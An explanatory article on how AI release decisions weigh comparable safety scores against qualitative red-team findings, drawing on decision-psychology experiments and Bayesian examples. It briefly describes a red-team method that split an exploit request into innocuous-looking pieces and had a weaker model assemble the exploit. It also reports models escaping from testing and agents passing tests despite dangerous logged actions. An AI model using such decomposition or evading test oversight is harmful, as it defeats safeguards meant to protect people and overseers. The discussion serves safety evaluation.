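# Safety scores and red-team findings in decisions to release AI models

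## What safety scores and red-team findings are, and how a release is decided

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for safety before they release it. The tests produce two kinds of evidence. The first is numerical and can be compared across models, such as the share of harmful requests each model refused (98% for the new model, say, and 97% for the old one). The second is qualitative, such as a tester's report on how a safeguard failed, a transcript of a conversation that went wrong, or a specialist's doubt. The people who decide on a release have to weigh one kind against the other. They may give the numbers too much weight because numbers are so easy to compare. Whether they do depends on how people handle evidence, how good the tests are and how companies organise their decisions.

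### Scores, red teaming and the documents around them

A safety score is a number from a repeatable test of a model's safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives a typical example. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measured the share of responses that did not help with the harm. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34%. Those scores are for the models as software developers access them, without Anthropic's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. With the system prompt that Anthropic adds on its consumer site, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Opus 5, at 99.53% compared with 98.54%. Even when models take the same test, a comparison of their scores should therefore state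 which configuration was tested.

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave badly to learn how it fails. Before the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired a firm called Trajectory Labs, whose testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. They tried to get the model to produce working exploits, which are programs or pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws, for flaws that were already public. They also looked for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards on many tasks. They found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. However, they split the job into pieces that looked defensive or educational, never showed the model the target, and collected material that a second, weaker model helped turn into a working exploit in four sessions.

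That last discovery is a qualitative finding, which is evidence in words or examples, without a number that can be compared across models. The hours and request counts show how much effort the testers made, but the description of the method is the useful part.

Red teaming can also produce a number called the attack success rate, which is the fraction of attack attempts that, in a grader's judgement, made the model misbehave. For example, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful queries and 100 that had both good and bad uses, and extracted useful information for two of the 200. If each query counts as one attempt, the attack success rate would be 1%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* that red teaming yields both qualitative and quantitative information, and that people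 increasingly use the quantitative part to compare systems.

A system card, or model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and their results. Cards vary in length and detail. The one for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, while Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers to an earlier model's card for its safety policies and its approach to evaluation. The safety results it lists come from automated tests, "not human evaluation or red teaming", and Google DeepMind gives them only as percentage changes from another model, without absolute scores.

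The card is based on a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does about them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that also evaluates models, twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds.

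A threshold is a level of capability or risk that is meant to trigger a decision or a safeguard. It can be defined without a figure. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, called Critical, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

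In September 2026 OpenAI decided, based on both test scores and expert testing, that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the test's answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser, and it broke through the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying machine.

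ExploitBench measures what a model can do, so its result is a capability score. A safety score measures whether the model refrains from harmful actions or whether its safeguards stop it. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both kinds of score are used in the same release decision, where a high capability score raises concern and a high refusal rate eases it.

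### From tests to release

Developers differ in the details, but a review at a large company runs roughly as follows.

Automated tests come first because they are inexpensive and easy to repeat. OpenAI runs what it calls scalable evaluations on every model its framework covers. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score that staff set in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a real threshold. OpenAI says it relies on these evaluations because it releases models more often than it used to and needs tests that can keep up. Refusal tests, such as the one on which Fable 5.1 scored 94.67%, also belong to this stage.

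Experts then talk with the model, or read transcripts of its test conversations, and note what they observe. At Anthropic, policy specialists compared Fable 5.1's transcripts with its predecessor's in each risk area. They noticed that in long conversations the model sometimes gave in on a point where it had earlier held firm, and that it was somewhat easier to persuade by presenting a harmful request as an academic exercise.

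Red teaming, done partly by company staff and partly by outside contractors, overlaps with this. The developer may then run an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the developer compares their ratings and habits with those of users on the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this test as the last check on ChatGPT updates.

Under OpenAI's framework, staff compile the results of the scalable evaluations into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them. A Safeguards Report covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well the protections work and what risk remains. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior staff from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive",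 which may involve expert red teaming, laboratory studies or an outside assessment.

If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may seek no further evidence. It therefore receives scores on dangerous capabilities by default, but much of the slower human evidence only on request. OpenAI adds that the finding "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a low score does not bind the group.

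The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Besides approving or rejecting a release, a developer can delay it, release versions with different restrictions, or patch a weakness and go ahead. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Anthropic released one model as Fable 5.1 for everyone and as Mythos 5.1, with looser restrictions, for vetted users.

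The developer publishes the model's system card last. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each risk area and its reasons for the decision, with redactions where it considers them necessary. Outsiders therefore usually see the evidence after the decision is made, and only the evidence the developer has selected.

*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used nearly the old wording of the Critical threshold to judge Astra.

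### Numerical is one thing, comparable another

Evidence is comparable if it uses a scale that also applies to other models or versions, so that a reader can see how they differ. This is a separate matter from whether the evidence is expressed in numbers or words.

Assessments can be compared even when they are expressed in words rather than numbers. According to METR, Microsoft uses written descriptions to sort models into low, medium, high and critical risk, so the difference between two models at different levels is clear. Biology experts who had red-teamed both Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor rated the newer model as equal or lower.

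Safety scores also can't always be compared with each other. Anthropic grades long test conversations with a separate guide for each risk area and warns that these scores "should not be compared across categories". Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% of the child-safety conversations and 60% of those on suicide and self-harm, but this difference doesn't show that the model handles child safety better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that scores in older cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change.

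Three sorts of evidence are awkward to place.

A grade from 1 to 10 that records one expert's impression is of little use for comparing models unless the same expert, or one with the same standards, graded both. A written scale only partly solves this problem. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1 from 0 to 4 on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what a person could do without it, and defined each level in a sentence. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which matches level 3, while a third gave it 0. The average is 2, which none of them gave. Such a grade is best treated as shorthand for a qualitative finding, and the reader needs the reasons behind it.

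A red-team memo may include a count that is available for only one model. In one of Anthropic's exercises, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of nine participants said that they could not have completed the task without the model. This count is informative, but it cannot be used to compare models because Anthropic reports no matching figure for any other. Such a count can become comparable later if someone repeats the exercise with another model, using the same task and time limit and similarly skilled participants.

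The third case is a transcript that another model grades. To measure political even-handedness, Anthropic gives its model 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing viewpoints, and a Claude model scores the answers. The scores are comparable as long as the grader and its instructions stay fixed. They still depend on judgement, which the grader applies thousands of times in the same way. This consistency does not guarantee validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures, because a grader that overlooks a kind of flaw will overlook it in every model.

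All these forms can apply to a single topic, such as suicide and self-harm. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.30% of single risky requests on this topic. In long simulated conversations, where another Claude model played the user, it behaved appropriately in the 60% of cases reported above, with a margin of error of 14 points either way. The improvement over Mythos 5, which scored 54%, was smaller than that margin. In a qualitative finding, Anthropic's reviewers reported that the model sometimes treated self-harm as an understandable way of coping, even while discouraging it. Anthropic changed the system prompt on its consumer site before launch and says this removed part of the problem.

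### An invented example: versions A and B

In a simpler, made-up case, a company plans to replace version A of its chatbot with version B. B scored better than A on the same two automated tests. The red team also wrote a two-page memo reporting that 3 of 12 testers saw B encourage distressed users' harmful plans in long conversations, but no one has tested A this way.

| Evidence | Version A | Version B |
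|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Attack success rate | 6% | 3% |
| Testers who saw the model encourage distressed users' harmful plans | no test | 3 of 12 |

B fails to refuse 16 of every 1,000 harmful requests in the test, compared with 29 for A, and attacks on B succeed half as often. Neither score comes from long conversations with distressed users, since A received both scores without being tested in such conversations. The improvement is real for what the tests cover, but the scores don't measure the memo's subject.

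The memo also has gaps. It gives a figure for B, 3 in 12, but none for A, which may encourage such plans just as often or more often. If so, keeping A protects nobody. The figure also doesn't measure the rate of harm among users, because the testers were few and were looking for trouble. Even if the twelve were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying share would run from about 5% to 57%.

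A reviewer who saw only the first two rows of the table would release B. With the third row, the decision depends on things the table does not show: how likely A is to behave the same way, how serious the harm would be, and how long the company would have to wait for the same twelve testers to try A.

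## What it means for scores to crowd out findings

A score crowds out a finding when reviewers give the finding less weight than it deserves as evidence because a comparable number is present. The reviewers of version B might read the red team's memo and release the model anyway, but the release alone wouldn't show that crowding out had occurred. They may have given the memo the weight it deserved, or given it too little for a reason unrelated to the number.

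### Findings that lose for other reasons

Sometimes better evidence rightly outweighs a finding. If the company had put B through thousands of long conversations with distressed users and seen almost no harmful replies, the reviewers could take the memo seriously and still release B.

Managers may also accept that a warning has merit and go ahead for commercial reasons. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the company's models escaped from testing. The employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The executives did not cite a good score, and better methods of weighing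 evidence would not have changed the deadline.

Other findings are too vague to use. For *Beyond metrics*, Martin, McKee and Dixon-Woods (2015) interviewed 107 people, mostly managers and clinicians, about quality and safety in England's National Health Service. The interviewees valued informal reports from staff and patients, but struggled to tell serious concerns from everyday grumbling and lasting problems from one-offs. A tester who writes only that B "seems worse" gives reviewers little evidence. They are right to give the report little weight, but they should still ask the tester what happened.

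### Four routes

A finding can be crowded out at four points between the test and the decision.

The first way scores can crowd out a finding is that nobody looks for it. A company with good scores may see no reason to pay twelve testers, just as OpenAI's advisory group may ask for no deep dive when capability scores are low. This is the hardest way to detect afterwards because no memo records the finding.

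A finding can also drop out of the summary that decision-makers read. *Information*, a survey of finance research (Liberti and Petersen, 2019), describes hard information as quantitative, easy to store and easy to pass on impersonally. A slide has room for B's refusal rate but not for a two-page account of how conversations went wrong. Summaries can also remove detail from numbers. Interviewees in *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety* wanted boards to see trends within the hospital, not just an overall rating of red, amber or green.

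In the third route, the decision-makers read the finding and discount it. In April 2025, OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update that had good test results and user ratings, although some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. The error here is in the decision-makers' judgement, whereas when a finding is left out of the summary, they may weigh everything they were shown correctly and still make the wrong decision.

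Finally, someone may turn the finding into a score that loses its content. If the company files the memo on B as "conversation risk: 3 out of 12", that entry leaves out what the users said, what B encouraged and how hard the testers had to push. Martin and colleagues found hospital managers doing something similar when they pulled out the common themes from patients' stories and so risked losing the unusual complaint that was correct. As Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, rescoring or aggregating a result can at best preserve the information it holds about the model's safety, and can never add to it.

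Turning findings into scores is still often useful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of red teaming as a possible "precursor" to automated, quantitative tests. A test built from the memo could also be run on version A, which would fill the gap in the table. But information is lost when the score replaces the memo.

### How much weight the memo deserves

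Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can show how informative the memo on B is. The figures below are invented. Suppose that, before any testing, a new version has a 10% chance of a serious defect, in this case a tendency to encourage distressed users' harmful plans. The automated tests barely measure this tendency, so 90% of defective versions would get good scores, compared with 95% of sound ones. The testers would flag 60% of defective versions and 15% of sound ones.

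Out of 1,000 such versions, 100 have the defect. Of those, 90 score well, and the testers flag 54 of the 90. Of the 900 sound versions, 855 score well, and the testers flag about 128 of the 855. In total, about 182 versions score well and are flagged, and 54 of these have the defect, so the chance that B is defective is about 30%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds, the chance that the defect exists divided by the chance that it doesn't:

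$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.90}{0.95}\times\frac{0.60}{0.15}\approx 0.42$$

Odds of 0.42 equal a probability of 0.42/1.42, or 30%. The second and third fractions are likelihood ratios. Each is the probability of the evidence if the defect exists, divided by its probability if the defect doesn't exist. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The good scores have a ratio of 0.95, so they barely change the odds, while the flag has a ratio of 4 and quadruples them.

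Now suppose the automated tests do include long conversations with distressed users, so that only 10% of defective versions would score well. The scores' ratio drops to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and the final probability to about 4.5%.

| Chance that B has the defect | Tests miss the defect | Tests cover the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 10% | 10% |
| After good scores | 9.5% | 1.2% |
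| After good scores and a flag | 30% | 4.5% |

The flag multiplies the odds by four in both columns. Reviewers who quadruple the odds and end up at 4.5% have given the memo its full weight, and the scores have fairly outweighed it. The scores have crowded out the memo if the same reviewers would quadruple the odds without scores, but move only from 9.5% to 11% when they also see scores that miss the defect.

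The format of the evidence doesn't affect the calculation. An automated test that caught 60% of defective versions and wrongly flagged 15% of sound ones would deserve the same weight as the testers. The scores have weight in the right-hand column because the tests behind them cover the defect.

False alarms matter as much as detection. If the testers flagged half of all sound versions, their flag would raise the probability only to 11%. Kaur makes the same point about attack success rates with another invented example. Two attack methods each succeed against 90% of unsafe models, but the first succeeds against 10% of safe models and the second against 85%. One failed attempt with the first method is better evidence of safety than five failed attempts with the second.

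The value of a good score also depends on how common the harm is. Kaur examines how well a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, can distinguish a model with a given rate of harmful answers from one with half that rate. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, a run with no harmful answers multiplies the odds in favour of the safer model by about 14. If it is 1 in 10,000, the same result raises those odds by less than 3%, while a single harmful answer nearly doubles the odds in favour of the less safe model. These results assume that the prompts are approximately independent, but benchmark prompts often share templates.

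In practice nobody knows figures like the 60% and 15%, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the testers flagged 30% of sound versions instead of 15%, B's chance of being defective would be 17%. The example also assumes that a good score doesn't change how likely the testers are to flag a defective version.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They published their answers in words such as "weak confirmation" rather than numbers, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. *Assessing confidence in frontier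 AI safety cases* (2025) is more optimistic about using numbers. It suggests a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate probabilities separately and revise them after seeing the group's answers. A developer could also record how often its testers' flags turn out to be right.

### From a probability to a decision

A 30% chance of a defect doesn't settle whether to release B, because that also depends on what each mistake would cost. Doctors face a similar problem when they must decide on treatment without a certain diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, describe the classic rule, which is to treat if the probability of disease is above

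$$\frac{1}{1+B/H}$$

where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. For a release, delay takes the place of treatment. *B* becomes the harm avoided by holding back a defective version, and *H* the cost of holding back a sound one. Kaur derives an equivalent rule for AI models.

If the harm is five times as bad as a needless delay, the threshold is about 17%. If the tests miss the defect, the company should release B on the scores alone (9.5%) but delay it once the testers raise a flag (30%). If the tests cover the defect, it should release B despite the flag (4.5%). If the harm is twice as bad as a delay, the threshold rises to 33%, and the company should release B in either case, even after giving the memo full weight. If the harm is twenty times as bad, the threshold is just under 5%, and scores that miss the defect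 would not justify a release even before anyone had consulted the testers.

The same figures can be used to work out when a finding is worth looking for. If the harm is five times as bad as a needless delay and the tests miss the defect, releasing B on its scores has an expected loss of 0.48 needless delays (9.5% times five). If the company consults the testers first and delays only when they raise a flag, the expected loss falls to 0.33. It should therefore consult them if doing so costs less than 0.15 of a needless delay. If the tests covered the defect, the company would release B whatever the testers reported, so consulting them would not improve this decision. A company that never looks for a finding has therefore let scores crowd it out only if looking would have been worthwhile.

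### The argument, premise by premise

The case that real release decisions underweight findings has five premises and a conclusion, and evidence could count against any of them.

1. People give comparable numbers more weight than they deserve. The main support comes from the experiments of Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does Counting Change What Counts?*, in which, as Knowledge at Wharton's *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision-making* puts it, quantitative attributes "crowded out" qualitative ones. The premise would fail for AI releases if the effect disappeared among people who know the tests well and have a lot at stake.

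2. Organisations reinforce the habit. Martin and colleagues cite the public inquiry into Stafford Hospital, where serious problems with care went uncorrected for years, which found that "statistics and reports were preferred to patient experience data". They also link the failure to a preference among the hospital's leaders for flattering information, so the appeal of numbers may not have been the main cause. Evidence that committees correct their members' bias, for example by asking for testers' memos as persistently as they ask for scores, would count against this premise.

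3. Release decisions have the form in which this happens. Reviewers compare a new version with an old one on shared scores, and then have to fit in findings that exist only for the new one. Procedures for doing so can be thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for its mechanism to incorporate red-team findings into risk modelling, although the developer did use red teamers to help identify safeguards. The premise would be wrong if a serious finding could block a release by itself, whatever the scores. OpenAI promised something close to this for problems with model behaviour in May 2025.

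4. The scores are less informative than they look. Barrett and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. OpenAI added a similar caution to its GPT-6 Astra card a few days after publication, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". If scores turned out to predict the problems that appear after release, this premise would be false. It would also be false if reviewers already knew the scores' limits and discounted them by the right amount.

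5. Findings carry information that the scores lack. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that tests of AI agents usually report only whether the agent passed or failed. An agent can pass after taking dangerous actions that appear only in its logs. But if testers flagged sound versions as often as defective ones, their findings would add nothing, so this premise depends on how accurate experts are. It would also fail if reviewers could predict the useful findings from the scores.

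6. Therefore, release decisions give findings less weight than they deserve. This follows only as a tendency, and other forces could cancel it out. A vivid transcript may alarm reviewers more than it should, for example, or they may fear the blame for ignoring a written warning. A direct test would give two groups of experienced reviewers the same memo, one group with scores that miss the defect and one without any scores. If the memo changed both groups' odds by the same factor, the scores would not be causing reviewers to discount it. Real decisions are harder to interpret. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of a model over safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). That would count against the conclusion if a qualitative finding had prevailed over good scores, but not if the scores were bad.

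## How people weigh numbers against words and stories

The best evidence that people give numbers extra weight comes from Chang and colleagues, who ran 21 preregistered experiments with about 23,000 participants. In most of them, participants chose between two options, each better than the other on one attribute. The researchers randomly chose one attribute to show as a number and showed the other in words, icons or a bar graph. They tried to keep the information the same.

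### Quantification fixation

In the first experiment, 1,000 people chose between two hotels. Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had five stars, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had three. Some participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as cash symbols, and 51.6% of them chose Luxe. The others saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as stars, and 33.0% chose Luxe. Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation, the tendency to favour the option that is better on whichever attribute appears as a number.

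The hotel experiment shows that format changes choices, but not which group chose badly. Experiment 2, with 2,000 participants, comes closer to showing that because some participants saw both attributes in the same format. All of them imagined promoting one of two software engineers. The first had a 95% chance of advancing through the ranks and a 70% chance of staying with the company, while the second had chances of 80% and 90%, respectively. The verbal versions used phrases such as "almost certain" for 95% and "likely" for 70%, and the researchers told participants which percentage each phrase stood for.

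When advancement and retention were both given as numbers, 27.9% of people chose the engineer who was likelier to advance. When both were given in words, 32.7% did, a difference small enough to be chance. The share rose to 44.2% when only advancement was a number and fell to 21.8% when only retention was. So when only one attribute was a number, choices shifted toward that attribute. A reviewer with a refusal rate and a red-team memo also has to weigh a number against words.

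If showing an attribute as a number never made anyone care about it less, the same figures imply that the format affected the choice of only about 22% of participants, and the other 78% would have picked the same engineer either way. Those affected presumably found the choice close.

The effect varied in size across settings. The table below gives the share of participants who chose a particular option in seven of the experiments. The used-car and social-media results come from *Supplementary Materials for “Does counting change what counts?”*, which describes 13 of the 21 experiments.

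| Choice | Option counted | Its stronger attribute as a number | Its weaker attribute as a number | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rated, more expensive | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Conference venue | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Worker to hire, for real pay | Better at maths, worse at judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Charity, real donation, in person | Better finances, worse culture | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
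| Charity, real donation, national sample | Same charity | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |
| Used car | Better condition, less safe | 62.8% | 23.6% | 39.2 |
| Charity, vote through a social-media advert | Same charity as above | 48.3% | 35.6% | 12.7 |

The conference experiment (1c) tested whether the effect arose only because people were unsure what the words meant. When participants chose, they could see a key in which "excellent" stood for 5, "moderate" for 3 and so on, and the effect was still about 17 points. The social-media result is the weakest in the table because only 236 people voted and the difference could be due to chance.

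The hiring experiment is the most useful for judging whether giving numbers extra weight is a mistake, because it had a right answer. Participants hired another online worker and earned five cents for every trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They knew the worker's scores in a maths game and in a game about judging angles, and the maths scores better predicted trivia scores. Participants who saw maths as a number earned 28 cents on average, while those who saw angles as a number earned 26 cents. Favouring the number helped participants when it was the stronger evidence and cost them money otherwise. Quantification fixation would therefore do little harm at a company whose safety scores were its best evidence.

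### Comparison fluency and its rivals

Chang and colleagues attribute the effect partly to comparison fluency, meaning how easily people can use information to judge differences, and how easy it feels. Subtracting 97.1 from 98.4 is easier than working out how much worse one description of a failure is than another, and people may be less confident when they compare descriptions.

If ease of comparison matters, awkward numbers should influence choices less than simple ones. In Experiment 4, 2,000 people voted on two proposals for a park, one with a higher score for benefit to the community and one with a higher score for efficiency. Some saw simple scores, 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same values as 51/68 and 23/92. With simple scores, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park when benefit was shown as a number, compared with 75.0% when efficiency was. With awkward fractions, the effect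 disappeared and even reversed slightly, with shares of 72.7% and 78.4%.

In a second version of the park experiment, awkward fractions such as 39/52 reduced the effect less than in the first, from about 34 points to 25, according to the *Supplementary Materials*. Awkward fractions therefore weaken the influence of numbers but don't reliably remove it.

Experiment 5 tested whether the effect varied with people's skill and comfort with numbers. A nationally representative sample of 602 American adults chose which charity would receive a dollar, took a four-question test of their skill with numbers, and filled in a questionnaire about their comfort with them, with items such as how good they were at calculating a 15% tip. The effect was about 30 points for someone of average comfort, and it grew by about 10 points for each extra point on the questionnaire's six-point scale. Scores on the skill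 test made no detectable difference to the effect.

Technical staff may not be immune to this effect. People who work with benchmarks every day are probably comfortable with numbers, and the people in this sample who were more comfortable with numbers showed a larger effect. But the sample was drawn from the general public, and specialists who are comfortable with numbers may also know what a particular test leaves out.

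Two further experiments measured fluency by asking participants, after they chose, how comfortable and confident they felt using each piece of information and how easy it felt to use. When the researchers controlled for these ratings, the effect fell from 29.5 points to 25.6 in one experiment and from 35.4 to 29.0 in the other, so reported fluency accounts for roughly a sixth of the effect. The true share could be larger, since three questions asked after the choice are a crude measure, or smaller, if participants rated information as easy to use because they had just used it. The researchers expect that quantification fixation has several causes.

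They tested a number of other explanations and found little support for them:

- **Importance.** People might assume that whoever measured an attribute thought it mattered. But when participants saw a sample restaurant listing with the values left blank, 72.4% said cost mattered more than travel time if cost was going to be a number, and 76.4% said so if travel time was.
- **Precision.** The effect was just as large when the number was a range, such as $25 to $45, as when it was a single price.
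- **Misjudged differences.** People might underestimate the gap between two bars on a graph. Asked directly, 77.6% correctly answered that the gap between the bars equalled the gap between the numbers. Asking them before they chose did not noticeably weaken the effect.
- **Familiarity.** The effect persisted when the alternative to a number was a letter grade, such as an A in place of 93–97%.
- **Carelessness.** A compulsory ten-second wait before choosing left a difference of about 28 points.

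Memory may play a small part. In a repeat of the hotel experiment, participants recalled 93.3% of the numbers and 91.7% of the icons correctly, but differences in recall did not predict what they chose.

One largely untested explanation is that people find numbers more trustworthy or believe that experts trust them more. This could matter a great deal for safety scores, because a refusal rate from a standard test may seem more objective than a tester's account of the same model. A hotel's price, by contrast, is no more credible when written in digits. Reviewers may also prefer numbers because they are easier to defend to a superior, a motive that an anonymous online survey would barely capture.

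### Attributes that two options share

In these experiments, the numerical information and the information in another format were always available for both options. In a release review, the red team's finding often exists only for the new version. An older line of research isolates that difference.

Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional commensurability and cue utilization in comparative judgment*, asked people which of two students would get better grades in college. Both students had a score on one attribute, such as English, and each had a score on another that the other student lacked, such as quantitative aptitude for one and the need to achieve success for the other. People gave a score more weight when both students had it than when only one did. Since all the attributes were scores, a preference for numbers over words can't explain the result. The psychologists' explanation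 is that people find it easier to compare two things on one scale than across different scales.

An invented example shows why the extra weight is a mistake. Suppose English, quantitative aptitude and motivation predict college grades equally well and are unrelated, and that the average score on each is 0. Student A has 0.5 in English and 0 in quantitative aptitude. Student B has −0.5 in English and 1.5 in motivation. The best guess for A's missing motivation score and B's missing quantitative score is the average, 0, so A's total is 0.5 and B's is 1.0. Someone who counts English double gets 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, and wrongly predicts that A will get better grades.

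The same reasoning applies to version B of the chatbot. The missing figure for version A is no reason to leave the memo on B out of the comparison, because reviewers can estimate that figure from what testers usually find in similar models. People seem inclined to make the mistake of leaving the memo out.

Slovic and MacPhillamy cautioned some participants not to give the shared score extra weight, but the effect was as strong as before. Telling participants the correct answers and rewarding them for accuracy didn't reduce it either. If reviewers are like these participants, a reminder in a company's procedures to take qualitative findings seriously will achieve little.

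Accounting researchers have found much the same thing in a setting closer to a company's own decisions. A balanced scorecard is a set of performance measures for a business unit, some common to every unit and some unique to one. Lipe and Salterio (2000) found that people who evaluated performance with these scorecards relied on the common measures and disregarded the unique ones. Banker, Chang and Pizzini confirmed this in *The Balanced Scorecard*, but also found that evaluators relied more on strategically relevant measures than on common ones when they received detailed information on how the measures related to the unit's strategy.

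The bias seems common but not universal. Kang and Fredin (2012), who tested feedback as a way to overcome it, describe their study as one of many to find it, but Gagne, Hollister and Tully found in *Using the Balanced Scorecard* that evaluators used both kinds of measure. The result from Banker and colleagues is encouraging because people who review releases usually have this kind of background information. A reviewer who understands that the company expects trouble in long conversations, and that the refusal test contains none, has a specific reason to weigh the memo, which a general warning would not provide.

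### Judging one option alone

Numbers can also lose to other information, and one reason is that they may mean little on their own. Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, lists the average offers:

| How people saw the dictionaries | Dictionary A (10,000 entries, like new) | Dictionary B (20,000 entries, torn cover) |
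|---|---|---|
| One alone | $24 | $20 |
| Both together | $19 | $27 |

People who saw only one dictionary could not tell whether 20,000 entries was a lot, but they all knew that a torn cover was a defect. Seeing both dictionaries let people compare the number of entries, which most would agree matters more than the cover if they plan to use the book.

Evaluability is how readily people can judge whether a value is good or bad. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies in which people's preferences reversed depending on whether they saw the options together or one at a time, and argued that differences in evaluability explain the reversals. In one experiment in Hsee (1998), people judged a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they saw one set at a time.

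In a release review, a score's influence is therefore likely to depend on whether reviewers have another score to compare it with. A refusal rate of 98.4% is hard to interpret by itself, whereas anyone can understand a memo reporting that the model encouraged someone to hurt themselves. If reviewers also see that the previous version scored 97.1%, they can recognize the new score as an improvement. They can't make a similar comparison for the memo, because there is no memo on the previous version.

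One of the newer experiments is in some tension with Hsee's findings. Chang and colleagues also showed people a single hotel and asked whether they would book it. According to the *Supplementary Materials*, 72.4% would book Hotel Luxe when its rating was given as a number, and 40.2% when its price was. For the cheaper Hotel Milton, the format made no clear difference. Numbers probably had an influence here because the scenario gave the full range of prices and ratings, the kind of reference point that people judging a single dictionary lacked. Benchmarks often come with reference points too, such as a maximum score or a company's own indicative threshold, so numbers may also influence how people judge a model that has no predecessor.

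Comparison improved people's judgement of the dictionaries and the dinnerware, but it can also mislead. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often compare options side by side but then experience only the one they choose, so a difference that seemed important in the comparison may barely affect the experience. Someone who uses version B of the chatbot will probably never notice that it refuses 1.3 percentage points more harmful requests than A. This objection is weaker for safety than for hotels, because a difference in safety matters even if no individual user can perceive it. Across a million harmful requests like those in the test, B would give 13,000 fewer harmful answers than A.

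Hsee and colleagues (2009) found that numerical product specifications swayed consumers even when they could try the products themselves and the numbers added little or no information. The closest equivalent in a release review would be a team that forms a clear view of a model's behaviour after using it for a week, then changes its mind because of a benchmark score that barely covers that behaviour.

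### When a single case outweighs the statistics

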